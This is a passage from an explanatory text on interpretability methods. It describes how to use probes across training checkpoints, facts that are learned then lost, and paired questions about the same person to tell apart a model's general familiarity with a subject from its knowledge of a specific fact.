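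By the later checkpoint, the model has read more text and its other abilities have changed too, so the comparison also needs facts that the model still gets wrong at that point. Between the checkpoints, the subjects of these facts should have gained about as many mentions as the subjects of the learned facts. Suppose an internal score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 for the learned facts and from 0.38 to 0.60 for the facts that stay wrong. The rise of 0.22 in the second group estimates the effect of general training and exposure, which leaves 0.08 of the 0.30 rise in the first group for learning the fact. Probes need retraining at each checkpoint, since a direction that encodes a property early in training may encode it less well later.

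Facts that a model learns and then loses are especially useful because the number of times it has read about a subject can only grow during training. If the score falls when the model stops answering correctly, total exposure can't explain the fall, which is something no comparison between different subjects can show. Facts on the border between known and unknown may also flip by chance, so the researcher should count a fact as learned or lost only after getting the same result at several checkpoints in a row.

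### Two questions about one person

The other way to hold the subject fixed is to ask about different relations. A model may know where someone was born but not their occupation. Both questions concern the same name with the same exposure, so errors in measuring exposure by page views can't create a false gap. In the earlier invented example, page views that misplaced one fact in five left a false gap of about 0.18 after adjustment. Comparing two facts about one subject would have removed that gap, because the score in that example depended only on the subject.

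The relation is now a confound, as wording was before. Birthplaces may be harder than occupations, and the templates differ. The same remedy works. For every person whose birthplace the model gets right and occupation wrong, the researcher finds someone with the opposite pattern, and gives the two groups equal weight. This doesn't balance how often each answer appears with the subject in the training text. The model may have learned the fact from that co-occurrence, so adjusting for it could remove part of the difference between knowing and not knowing the fact.

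This design can separate a signal of general familiarity from a signal about one fact. Matching across people can also do this, but only as well as the popularity measure allows. A score that is equally high for a person's known birthplace and unknown occupation does not distinguish the two facts, even if it separates famous people from obscure ones well. When prompts begin with the name, only measurements taken after the name can differ between the two questions.
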